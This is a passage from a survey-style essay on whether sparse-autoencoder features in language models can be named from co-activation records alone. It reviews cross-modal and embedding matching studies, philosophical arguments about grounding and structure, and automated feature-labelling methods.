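*Signatures of cross-modal alignment in children's early concepts* (Aho, Roads and Love, 2023) gave simulated learners the names of a few objects and had them work out others from the relations among objects and among words. Each question presented two new objects and two new words to pair up. The learner compared each new object's distances to the known objects with each new word's distances to the known words, and chose the pairing in which they agreed better. All 418 concepts occurred in both the text and the photographs. With only 21 known pairs, the learners were right more than 80 per cent of the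 time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did better when the known concepts were ones that children typically learn early, which tend to have many close neighbours.

These results are impressive for such limited knowledge, but the learners had an easier task than the analyst. They knew that the two words belonged to the two objects, and only had to decide which word went with which object. Picking the right name for feature 4,071 from thousands of candidates would require much more precise relations.

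### Matching pictures to names without any pairs

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on the same internal relations between things as the models and their training data grow. Image models and language models learn from very different data, but under this hypothesis they converge because all the data reflect one world. For example, a cat should be closer to a dog than to an aeroplane in both kinds of model.

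Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers tested whether this agreement is close enough for label-free matching, using 32 image models and 27 language models. They began with ten everyday categories. For each, they averaged an image model's vectors over many pictures and a language model's vectors over several descriptions. They then looked for the pairing of image and language vectors that best preserved the distances between categories. Most combinations of models matched more categories correctly than the 10 per cent expected by chance. The best image models, which had learned from pictures alone, reached 80 per cent on one collection and 100 per cent on another with the same ten categories.

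Averaging the pictures in each category requires someone to have sorted them first. When a clustering algorithm formed the ten groups instead, the best combination gave 51.1 per cent of the pictures the right name. This test is closer to the analyst's situation, although the algorithm still received the correct number of groups and a list of exactly the right ten names.

For larger problems, the researchers started with collections of 100 categories and chose the subsets whose distances agreed best under the correct pairing, which they could do only because they knew that pairing. Some subsets of fewer than 40 categories then matched accurately, and accuracy fell as the subsets grew. Well-matched groups of categories therefore exist, but the experiment doesn't show how often a group chosen without the answer would match. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers also point out that an abstract idea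 such as freedom of speech may be present in text and absent from pictures. The reverse problem would arise for features that respond to punctuation or formatting, because a table of ordinary words has no entries for them.

### Translation without a dictionary

The oldest work on label-free matching concerns translation. If "doctor" often occurs near "hospital" in English, their German equivalents should often occur near each other too, even if the English and German texts are unrelated. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) traces attempts to find translations from such texts back to 1995. Later methods used word vectors. Some were designed to find a transformation that makes one language's vectors indistinguishable from the other's, and some used Gromov-Wasserstein transport.

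These methods can work well for similar languages, but only under certain conditions. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that a leading method did much worse for some languages whose words take many forms. It also did much worse when the texts came from different domains or when different algorithms had produced the two sets of vectors. Using words spelled identically in both languages as hints made the method more reliable, but numbered features have no spellings to compare. *IsoVec* (2022) notes that matching tends to fail for dissimilar languages and domains, where a method that needs no dictionary would be most useful.

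An analyst who used word counts as the reference system would face several of these problems at once. The items would be of different kinds, the relations would come from different procedures, and the texts might cover different subjects. The labelled dictionary of a similar language model, trained in the same way on similar text, would probably be a much better reference.

Matching has worked best between very similar systems. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched the vectors that different text encoders produce for whole passages. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one encoder's vectors into another's. It is trained so that translated vectors resemble the second encoder's own vectors, return to the originals when translated back, and keep their similarities to each other. Each encoder processed a different set of one million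 passages, so the method never had both encoders' vectors for the same text.

To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated the vector for a new passage and looked for the closest of 8,192 vectors from the other encoder. A random choice would be right about 0.01 per cent of the time. Vec2vec was right between 82 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the encoders. Some encoders were so similar that their vectors matched without translation, but for less similar encoders, untranslated vectors almost never matched. Gromov-Wasserstein matching also got almost nothing right in these harder cases, even though it had the advantage of working with two sets that contained the same passages.

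These test passages came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia text as the training passages. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1 per cent for one pair of encoders to 100 per cent for another. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several training runs because the method is unstable.

This work suggests that the analyst could try to name features indirectly, by matching the rows of the firing record, which are blocks of text, instead of its columns, which are features. Each block has a list of active features, and two blocks are similar if their lists overlap. If these similarities resembled those between the vectors of known passages, the analyst might learn roughly what each block was about, and could then label the features as usual. This would be harder than translating between two text encoders, because a list of active features is a different kind of description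 from an encoder's vector.

### How close unpaired matching comes to paired training

The most extensive results so far are from Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*. Their method, GeoWarP, first sorts the items of each system into 30 clusters and matches the cluster centres by solving a quadratic assignment problem, which is small enough at this scale to handle well. It repeats this 30 times with new samples and averages the results to estimate roughly which regions correspond. It then alternates between pairing individual items and rotating one system to bring the pairs as close together as possible.

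GeoWarP was applied to photographs and captions, with 21 combinations of an image model and a language model. Training used no information about which caption described which photograph. The score is the share of candidates that end up closer to an item than its true partner does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method and data | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Random matching | 0.5 |
| GeoWarP, photographs and captions from different collections | 0.236 |
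| GeoWarP, photographs and captions from one collection | 0.154 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million photographs with their captions | 0.0006 |

If the analyst's features matched a list of 4,096 names as well as the photographs matched captions from the same collection, an average of about 630 wrong names would rank ahead of the right one. With CLIP's score, only two or three would. GeoWarP mostly recovers the type of scene and the broad category of object, so it is much better at finding a broad subject than an exact name. It also sorted pictures into ten categories with an average accuracy of 47.4 per cent, where chance is 10 per cent.

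The result for different collections matters because no hidden pairs existed for the method to find, and an analyst using a reference system based on other text would be in the same position. Relations still replaced a good deal of labelling. For one combination of models, rival methods needed between 100 and 500 known pairs to equal the score GeoWarP reached with none.

How well matching works seems to depend more on how alike the two systems are than on what they contain. When GeoWarP matched text encoders with each other on the same type of text that Jha and colleagues had used, its score rounded to 0.0000. On this task vec2vec averaged 0.41 across repeated runs, not just the best one, which is not far from chance. The relations were evidently sufficient for matching, but vec2vec often failed to use them. GeoWarP scored 0.033 when matching brain scans of different people. Across seven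 fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, a standard measure of the similarity between two systems' relations explained 69 per cent of the variation in scores.

But that measure requires known pairs. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues say there is currently no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether two systems are similar enough to match. They also note that later research has questioned how far models converge and found that image and language models agree mainly on broad structure. The convergence described by the platonic representation hypothesis may therefore be enough to place a feature in the right region of a reference system, but not enough to name it.

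### A test for dictionary features

No study seems to have named dictionary features by matching a record of when they fire to a labelled system without shared inputs. The nearest work uses more information. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) matches features in different layers of one model. It describes each feature by the model's activations on the tokens where that feature fires most strongly, and matches two features if these sets of activations are close together. The method can compare layers because both process the same tokens, so activations in one layer can be matched to those in the other.

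A proper test would need two teams. One would have the text and the labels, and the other, in the analyst's position, would receive a firing record with shuffled columns and a labelled reference system based on different documents. The reference could be made harder in stages:

| Reference system | What differs from the analyst's record |
| --- | --- |
| The same dictionary | The text |
| A retrained dictionary for the same model | The text and some of the features |
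| A dictionary for another model | The text, the features and the model |
| Word co-occurrence counts | The text, and the items are words |

The analyst would compute the same measure of similarity in both systems, such as the cosine between rows of positive PMI scores, then run the matching from many starting points. The analyst would have to choose between the results using only the matching objective. The method should also allow features to stay unmatched, because two dictionaries share only some of their features and pairing every feature would guarantee many false names. The test should include features chosen at random, since selecting those that match well under the correct pairing would repeat the weakness of the larger experiments with pictures.

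Exact matches would be easy to count for the first reference system but harder for the others, where a feature may have only a near equivalent or none. For these other systems, the team with the text could test each label on newly written sentences, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. The team should also test each feature on sentences written to fit the label of another feature in the same cluster. If feature 4,071 was labelled "Tuesday" but fired just as strongly on sentences about Wednesday, the match would have identified the feature's general topic but not its specific meaning.

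If the matching succeeds, two controls would help explain why. The first would pair features by firing rate alone, because part of any agreement might come from common features matching other common features. The second would use a record from a randomised copy of the model to show how many names the text alone could account for.

Judging by the other experiments, matching to the same dictionary would probably succeed for many frequently firing features, since the two tables would differ only because of the text. Matching to a retrained dictionary might work for the features that both runs share. Matching to word counts might identify broad subjects but would probably give few correct names.

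## Do the grounding arguments rule out meaning from relations alone?

Matching can name feature 4,071 only by taking a name from a system that people have already labelled. Several well-known arguments in philosophy and linguistics imply that this is unavoidable, because relations among symbols cannot connect a symbol to what it is about. Philosophers call whatever makes that connection grounding. The arguments could be taken to show that a feature has no meaning of its own, or that nobody could work out its meaning from a firing record, but few of them support both conclusions.

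Suppose a thermometer on a roof sends a number to a computer every hour. Someone who finds the file, with no column heading, may not be able to tell whether the numbers are temperatures, prices or passenger counts. They are still temperatures, because of how the thermometer works. Feature 4,071 may likewise have a definite content that the analyst cannot discover, because the firing record leaves out both the layers that connect the feature to the text and the training that shaped that connection.

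### Any collection can have any structure

The oldest of these arguments concerns physics. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that perception reveals the structure of the external world but not its qualities. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compares such knowledge to what a blind man could be told about a picture, and argues that with only this knowledge, we would know almost nothing about the world.

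Two systems have the same structure, in this sense, if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. A group of people has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. Newman takes Russell to claim that some relation gives the world a certain structure W, and that we know nothing else about the relation. He objects that every collection of the right size has some relation with structure W, whatever its members are. We therefore learn from the claim only how many things there are.

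The proof copies the features' structure onto other objects. Suppose seven features form a ring. We can take any seven objects, assign one to each feature, and call two objects "linked" if their features are neighbours. The objects then form a ring too. So an analyst who says only that the features stand for seven things that some relation arranges in a ring has told us only how many things there are.

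The firing record itself is still informative, because it concerns a definite relation, firing on the same token, and the features could easily have failed to form a ring under it. The difficulty arises when the analyst moves from the features to what they represent. A claim about the things represented becomes informative again if the analyst can specify the relation among them, for example that neighbours in the ring often come up in the same passages. Teapots, comets and shoes would fail that test. Newman proposes a similar repair for Russell, who would have to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation between unperceived events, such as being close together in space and time.

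The analyst knows the relation from a description of how someone made the record, not from the ones and zeros. Knowing the relation still doesn't determine the subjects, since chess and bishops can share passages at the same rate as goalkeepers and penalties.

According to Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Russell apparently conceded the point in a letter to Newman, writing that he had been wrong to say we can know only the structure of the physical world. But Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing a crucial "not", so it is uncertain how much Russell conceded.

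### Which relations should count?

Newman anticipates the objection that "linked" is not a proper relation because it is just a list of pairs. In his example, four objects are named a, α, β and γ, and a is related to each of the others, but no other pair is related. (This is a small star, like the weekday cluster that Clarke and colleagues found.) He calls this relation fictitious when it is defined by listing its pairs. But the same pairs also stand in a real relation, since the two names in each pair come from different alphabets. Banning fictitious relations therefore excludes very little, and to ban unimportant ones, someone would have to compare the importance of relations while knowing only which objects they connect.

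Later philosophers have looked for a better restriction. Frigg and Votsis (2011) review several, including one based on David Lewis's view that some relations are natural and others are not. If only natural relations count, not every collection has every structure. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi object that properties once considered natural, such as being green or hot, turned out to be mixtures of several properties. Stathis Psillos objects that nobody can tell from their structure alone which relations are natural.

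Melia and Saatsi proposed instead to include claims about necessity, such as the claim that two properties occur together by law rather than by accident. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, replies that choosing the right kind of necessity again seems to require knowing what the properties are. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their proposal still needs natural properties.

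Smithson would count only relations that explain why a theory predicts well. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory of light was wrong about the ether, but it correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. According to the argument, this success would be a miracle unless unobserved relations with roughly the structure Fresnel described had caused the spot. Smithson would exclude arbitrary lists of pairs because they don't cause such effects.

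The analyst could adapt this reply. If a ring of features found in one half of the record reappears in the other half, something must keep producing it, whereas a relation invented for teapots and shoes would not reappear. This is a good reason to believe that the ring reflects something real in the text, the model or the dictionary, but it doesn't show whether the features represent the days of the week or some other seven subjects that writers mention in a cyclic pattern.

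Votsis accepts that limitation but denies that it makes structural knowledge worthless. We can know by arithmetic alone that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts two piles of objects and finds 256 has still learned something about those objects. Likewise, an observed structure is informative even though set theory guarantees that some relation has it. But the structure never picks out a unique relation or the things related. Lutz, in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. The first reduces structural knowledge to a number. The second says that we know the structure of the relations between objects "but not their identity", which fairly describes the position of an analyst who has found the ring but cannot tell that it represents the days of the week.

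### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarise it with his example of a learner who has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese words, so the learner never reaches anything outside the dictionary. A system that defines its symbols only by other symbols is in the same position. Harnad concluded that symbols need to be grounded in representations that come from the senses.

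A firing record is a poorer version of this dictionary, because its entries contain counts instead of definitions. Looking up feature 4,071 leads to 212 and 3,306, and looking those up leads to more numbers. Codebreakers sometimes manage to read an unknown script, but they already speak a language and know a good deal about what people write. An analyst who brings the same knowledge to the record has some chance of success, but would then be relying on more than the record.

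The argument applies much less well to the feature itself. A feature fires in response to the model's activations, which depend on the tokens the model has just read, so it isn't defined by its neighbours. Removing all the other columns from the record would leave this connection in place.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the speakers. Bender and Koller argue that if the other speaker then sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus will not understand them, because it cannot connect the word "coconut" to coconuts. The philosopher Iwan Williams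 retells the thought experiment in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025).

The argument rests on two definitions that Rhee (2026) sets out in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate. A system that receives only form gets only one side of this relation, so it cannot learn meaning.

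The analyst has less to work with than the octopus, which has the signals themselves and can try out replies. If the octopus can't discover what "coconut" refers to, an analyst with only a firing record and no outside knowledge can't either. But a feature could have two kinds of content here. It could represent text about coconuts, in the sense that it fires on passages that mention them. This is the covariation sense that the analyst set out to recover, and the octopus argument doesn't rule it out, because the model does read those passages. The feature could also represent the fruit itself, and only this kind of content requires a connection beyond language.

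Some philosophers think that text provides that connection too. According to Rhee, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen hold that a model's inputs are more than bare strings, because people have a history of using them to refer to things. People today can refer to Napoleon, whom they never met, because his name has passed from speaker to speaker. Steffen Koch argues that text written by a model can inherit reference in the same way. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that this doesn't solve the grounding problem, because models avoid it by using content that people have already grounded.

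On the inheritance view, the octopus's own message "coconut" could refer to coconuts even though the octopus hadn't discovered this and couldn't pick one out on a beach. Someone who accepts this view can therefore agree with Bender and Koller about what the octopus could find out but disagree about what its words mean.

### Two mathematical limits

William Merrill and colleagues (2021) replaced the octopus thought experiment with a question about computation. Their learner sees assertions that two expressions are equal, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and has to work out which expressions denote the same thing. Xie and Alanwar report that these assertions are enough to emulate meaning if the language is strongly semantically transparent, which means roughly that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Simple arithmetic meets this condition. A learner could put "2 + 2", "4" and "1 + 3" in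 one group and "2 + 3" and "5" in another, and answer every question about equality without any concept of quantity.

The result changes if an expression's value can depend on context, as the value of "x + 1" depends on x. Emulation can then be uncomputable, meaning that no program could do it. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, emphasise that for some languages, even a perfect learner with unlimited text and an "oracle" that supplies information about meaning could not recover which expressions are equivalent.

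Neither result carries over directly, because a firing record contains no assertions. The favourable one is still instructive, because the learner succeeds by knowing which expressions have the same meaning, not what they mean. Similarly, the analyst could notice that two features have identical columns and therefore, as far as the record shows, respond to the same thing.

Cheng and Cotterell set a limit that applies more readily to the analyst. They ask how often a listener could recover a speaker's intended meaning M from an utterance U without knowing the context C. Let H(M | U) be the number of bits of uncertainty about M that remain once U is known. This splits into two parts:

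H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first part is what stays unclear even in context, and the second is what only the context can resolve. If there are n possible meanings, the probability p of choosing the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. The limit holds for every way of representing the utterance, however much text went into learning it.

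Their test with real language used Mandarin pronouns, which speakers often leave out when the situation makes them obvious. A subtitle that reads "have chewing gum?" could be about "you", "she" or someone else. Of 904,996 subtitles, 20.3 per cent had dropped the pronoun. The formula gave a maximum accuracy of about 93 per cent, and none of the six models reached it. Reading the pronoun when it was there and guessing "I" when it was not would give 85 per cent accuracy, and the models did little better than that.

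The same formula applies to the analyst if M is the meaning of a feature and the firing record replaces the utterance. A perfectly symmetrical ring of twelve months leaves log₂ 12 bits of uncertainty about feature 4,071. The inequality then holds only when p = 1/12, so no method could do better than guessing.

The split is also useful with the text in place of the context. The uncertainty about a feature then divides into what would remain unclear to someone who had read the text and what the text would clear up. For a feature like "Arabic script", the first part is small, and for an analyst without the text the second could be very large. The calculation depends on there being a definite meaning to recover, so it can show how far a record falls short of revealing a feature's content, but not whether the feature has any. Cheng and Cotterell similarly caution about their own work that being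 able to decode a meaning from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Could relations be most of what meaning is?

Not everyone accepts that meaning has to depend on something outside language. Conceptual-role semantics holds that a state gets its meaning from its relations to a system's other states. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) apply this view to language models and, according to Xie and Alanwar, conclude that a model trained on text can capture important aspects of meaning.

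The view that meaning comes from relations alone fits some concepts very well. A bishop in chess is whatever piece starts in certain squares and moves diagonally, so a cork can replace a lost one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of dragons. The English word "dragon" has a vector close to those for "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese word has one close to those for "serpente" and "monstro". The two words translate each other even though there are no dragons for either to refer to. Words such as "and" and "if" don't seem to refer to anything in the world either.

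Relations alone explain the meaning of colour words less well. People born blind learn a great deal from language about what animals look like, and Xie and Alanwar report that blind people's knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but diverges on colour. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy similarly argue that models built from word distributions can approximate people's judgements of similarity, but not the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry. Relations may therefore make up nearly all of the meaning of "bishop" but less of the meaning of "red".

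Even if conceptual-role semantics is entirely right, firing patterns contain only part of a feature's role, because a role includes what a state leads the system to conclude or do. The patterns may show that features for smoke and fire often activate together, but not whether one affects the model's output about the other or whether the text simply mentioned both. Feature absorption can also distort the part of the role that the patterns do contain.

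Even with a complete description of feature 4,071's role, an analyst who wanted to say in English what the feature means would have to find the English word with the same role, and that requires knowing the roles of English words. So even under the theory that gives relations the largest part in creating meaning, the analyst has to match the feature with a reference system, though one that every English speaker already has.

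### Relations that a system uses

A more moderate view is that relations give internal states content only if the system uses those relations. Williams examines this view for language models. It starts from structural correspondence, which matches internal states to external things so that the relations among the states preserve the relations among the things. As Newman pointed out, such correspondences are everywhere, so philosophers who hold this view add conditions. The system must be performing a task, its performance must depend on its internal structure, and it must succeed because that structure resembles the relevant part of the world.

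Place cells are the standard example, and the relation between them is co-activation, which reflects how close together the cells' places are. In several models of how rats plan routes, the animal runs this network of cells without moving and uses its links to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, co-activation helps make the cells a map, as well as giving outside observers evidence about it.

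Two examples show how the conditions work. Slight differences in colour among neurons might happen to match some relation among nearby objects, but nothing in the brain responds to these colours, so they represent nothing. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The brain may well respond to the distances between patterns, but the match has nothing to do with how the frog catches flies, so the patterns don't represent the asteroids.

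Language models partly meet the first condition, since some seem to compute with relations between vectors. Williams cites work by Jack Merullo and colleagues in which adding the same vector to a model's activations turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

The second condition is harder to judge, because it depends on what a model's task is. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and for a few days hardly anyone hears about it. A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed to name the capital but has correctly predicted what most people would write. Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in looking at how the behaviour was established. Training on next tokens favours likely text whether or not it is true, which suggests that the model's states represent facts about language. Later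 training on human ratings can favour answers because they are true, and might therefore support the view that some states represent the world. Williams considers this a real possibility that needs more evidence. Many of the correspondences researchers have found also have a rival explanation. A model's states may match the relations among colours only because they match the statistics of colour words, which match the colours.

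A firing record doesn't show whether either condition holds, because it contains no task, no output and no interventions. The features also raise a difficulty that place cells do not, because the SAE is an addition to the model, and the model never uses the features' firing strengths to compute its next token. The co-firing of two features could therefore be irrelevant to the model, and the record can't rule this out. The interventions by Deng and colleagues suggest that many features stand for something the model does use, but they tested the effect of groups of features, not whether the model responds to the relations within a group.

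### Causes and history

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for grounding in a model's past. They call their version the vector grounding problem because language models compute with vectors instead of symbols. By Rhee's account, they separate five things that people have called grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | A representation and the thing it refers to |
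| Sensorimotor | Words or concepts and perception or action |
| Relational | Words and other words |
| Communicative | What the partners in a conversation understand |
| Epistemic | Words and stored knowledge |

They are mainly concerned with the referential kind. In their view, it requires that an internal state carry information about something in the world through a suitable chain of causes, and that the system's history have selected the state for carrying that information. They think relations between words are not enough to meet these conditions, though a system can meet them without direct contact with the world.

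A language model could meet both requirements without a camera or a body. Events on Tuesdays lead people to write about Tuesdays, their writing becomes training text, and training keeps the internal states that help predict it. Williams notes a serious obstacle: people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so the words in a text are an unreliable guide to what was there when someone wrote it. Rhee accepts the causal chain but doubts that it links single words to single things. A model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas because training has also preserved a wide pattern of descriptions, contrasts and corrections around each name.

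If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, feature 4,071 might well have a definite content, but the firing record would omit everything that gives it that content. Two identical records could even differ in meaning. If someone filled in a table by tossing coins and happened to reproduce the analyst's ten million rows, none of its columns would represent anything.

Their theory also raises a doubt about dictionary features. Dictionary training selects features that help reconstruct activations, whereas the model's own training selects states that help predict text. A feature that closely follows one of those states can reasonably inherit its content, but a feature that mixes several, as in the dictionaries that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied, may have no single state to inherit from. Its content could then be indeterminate, in which case no amount of text would give an analyst a precise label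 for it.

### Does alignment across the senses rescue the octopus?

Ramidi and Scharp argue that the agreement between models trained separately on text, images and sound undermines Bender and Koller's octopus argument, because text must then contain more information about the world than that argument allows. They say the models agree because things that occur together in people's experience, such as mountains, trails and camping, also occur together in what people write and photograph.

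They then give the octopus a camera. It could build a map of the images it collects, try many ways of fitting the map of the islanders' words onto the image map, and keep the best fit. From the position of "coconut" among the words, it could work out roughly what a coconut looks like without having seen one.

The best reply is that the grounding comes from the camera. Bender and Koller's claim was about a system that receives only form, whereas Ramidi and Scharp's description of the procedure starts with an octopus that already knows what one system's vectors refer to. Alignment can carry meaning to a system that lacks it, but only from one that already has it. In practice the transfer is also rather imprecise, since GeoWarP recovered types of scene far better than exact captions. Some of the agreement between systems may also come from the embedding methods rather than the world. Ramidi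 and Scharp acknowledge that different methods use similar mathematics, which might make their results look alike.

They also propose, more boldly, that words have their meanings because patterns of co-occurrence in the world cause the patterns of co-occurrence in text. If this is right, Bender and Koller are wrong to deny that a text-only model's words have meaning, and the model doesn't need a camera. But this proposal doesn't rely on relations alone either, because it requires the patterns to have the right causes, a test the table of coin tosses would also fail.

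The camera argument is more useful to the analyst than to the octopus, because the analyst can see, speaks a language and knows what coconuts are, and so already has the interpreted system that the procedure needs. The remaining question is how accurately the two systems can be matched, which no argument about grounding can settle.

### Content without discovery, and the reverse

The arguments differ in which of the two questions they address:

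| Argument | Does the feature have a content? | Can the analyst discover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newman's objection | Not from bare structure | Only if the relation is known, and then not uniquely |
| Harnad's dictionary | Yes, if something besides other features connects it to its subject | Not without outside knowledge |
| Bender and Koller's octopus | About text, yes; about the world, no | Not without outside knowledge |
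| Merrill and colleagues' proof | Assumes that expressions have one | At best, which items are equivalent |
| Cheng and Cotterell's bound | Assumes that it does | Only as far as the remaining uncertainty allows |
| Conceptual-role semantics | Yes, largely from its relations | By finding a known concept with the same role |
| Structural correspondence | Yes, if the model uses the relations | Not from firings, which don't show use |
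| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, with the right causes and history | Not from firings, which omit both |
| Ramidi and Scharp | Yes, if the world caused the pattern | Perhaps, with a second system already understood |

A feature can represent something definite even when co-activation patterns don't reveal what it is. The clearest example is a feature for March when the features for the twelve months form a symmetrical ring. It fires only on "March", so it clearly represents March in the covariation sense. But an analyst who sees only the co-activation patterns has a one in twelve chance of naming it correctly, because every position in the ring looks the same.

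The reverse can happen too. The random networks that Heap and colleagues tested had learned nothing, yet their features often received good labels. Those labels are correct by the standard of covariation, but by Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard the features represent nothing, because training never selected the network's states for carrying information. Matching could also name such features if the text made them fire in a recognisable pattern, but a successful match would not show whether the network used information about what the names describe.

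## What must be added to co-activation to name a feature?

If the firing record is not enough to name feature 4,071, an analyst could add other evidence. The smallest addition would be the meanings of a few other features. The text on which feature 4,071 fires would be a larger one. The analyst could go further by finding the words that the feature promotes, which requires access to the model's weights, or by testing what happens when the feature is removed or strengthened, which requires running the model.

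### A few known features

An anchor is a feature whose meaning the analyst already knows from other evidence. In the symmetrical ring of months, one anchor leaves only the calendar's direction undecided, and a second anchor settles the direction unless the two are six months apart. Two anchors can therefore be enough to name the other ten features, if the analyst knows that the ring is a calendar.

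Without a known pattern like the calendar, the analyst could spread labels along co-activation links, assuming that features that fire together share a subject. Suppose one anchor is about mathematics and has a score of 1, and another is about feelings and has a score of 0. Every other feature gets the average of its neighbours' scores, weighted by the strength of the links. Here are the links for three features that are really about algebra, hope and grief, though the analyst doesn't know this:

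| | Mathematics anchor | Feelings anchor | Algebra | Hope | Grief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra | 6 | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Hope | 9 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Grief | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | – |

If a, h and g are the three scores, then

a = (6 + 2h) / 8,  h = (9 + 2a + 2g) / 15,  g = 2h / 8.

The solution is a = 0.94, h = 0.75 and g = 0.19. With a cut-off of 0.5, the algebra and grief features get the right labels, but the hope feature is labelled "mathematics" because of the link of strength 9. That link could come from a stock phrase such as "I hope it is correct", which Jiang and colleagues found in answers to mathematical problems. Without the link, h would fall to 0.30 and the label would be right.

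This method can only assign the labels it starts with. It would label a feature for tax law as mathematics or feelings, whichever the feature was linked to more closely. More anchors would help, and simulated learners did well with only 21 known concepts, though they were choosing between just two pairings. But someone has to identify each anchor first, which requires a kind of evidence that takes more work to gather.

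### The text on which a feature fires

Reading the text on which feature 4,071 fires would show directly what it covaries with, and so distinguish a ring of months from a ring of chords. But nobody can read examples for millions of features, so researchers have automated the work.

In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI described a system in which a language model reads passages with the activating words marked and then writes a label. If the marked phrases were "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", for example, the label might be "idioms". The full paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduces five ways to score such labels. These are three of the tests that EleutherAI described:

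| Test | What a language model does with the label |
| --- | --- |
| Detection | Decides which passages activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Decides which passages have the correct words marked |
| Generation | Writes new passages that should activate the feature |

The detection test uses 50 passages that activate the feature, from weakly to strongly, and 20 random passages that do not. Broad labels pass too easily because the non-activating passages are random. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but few random passages contain "stop", so the error would rarely lower the score. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and its score would drop because it misses the activating passages with "won't".

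Automatic labels were similar to those people wrote. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. But in the fuzzing test, the scoring model largely failed to detect when the wrong words were marked. In the generation test, sentences generated from a significant fraction of the labels did not activate the feature. Labels based only on the examples that activated a feature most strongly also did worse than labels based on examples of all activation strengths.

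Co-activation could make these tests harder to pass. If features 4,071 and 212 often fire in the same passages, then passages that activate 212 but not 4,071 are good tests of a label for feature 4,071. EleutherAI tried a related approach using features with similar decoder directions, but did not thoroughly account for features that fire together.

More recent work uses AI agents to investigate and describe individual neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions by detection, by predicting activations and by constructing new inputs. They conclude that concise descriptions can predict when neurons fire, although researchers had long thought that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be interpreted directly. One "Colorado" neuron also fires, in rare cases, on text about tornadoes, which a label based on a few typical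 passages could easily miss.

A high score also doesn't show that the network has learned anything, since features from randomized copies of the largest Pythia model scored about as well as features from the original.

### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) compares automatic labels with what features do. It uses published dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote from text examples.

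Only some of the labels were accurate. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. But a feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". One labelled as being about Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone.

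Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee. To test whether the differences between the labels matched differences between the features, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés. After rescaling, the intended feature was the most active for only two of the five lists. The labels were right about the broad subject but not about how the features differed.

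These examples show that accurate-looking labels can be wrong, but not how often, because Ronge and colleagues selected the features and did not claim that they were representative. A simple test could have caught some of the errors, if someone had thought of it. For example, testing a coffee label on words that begin with "coff" would have exposed the problem with "coffin".

### The words a feature promotes

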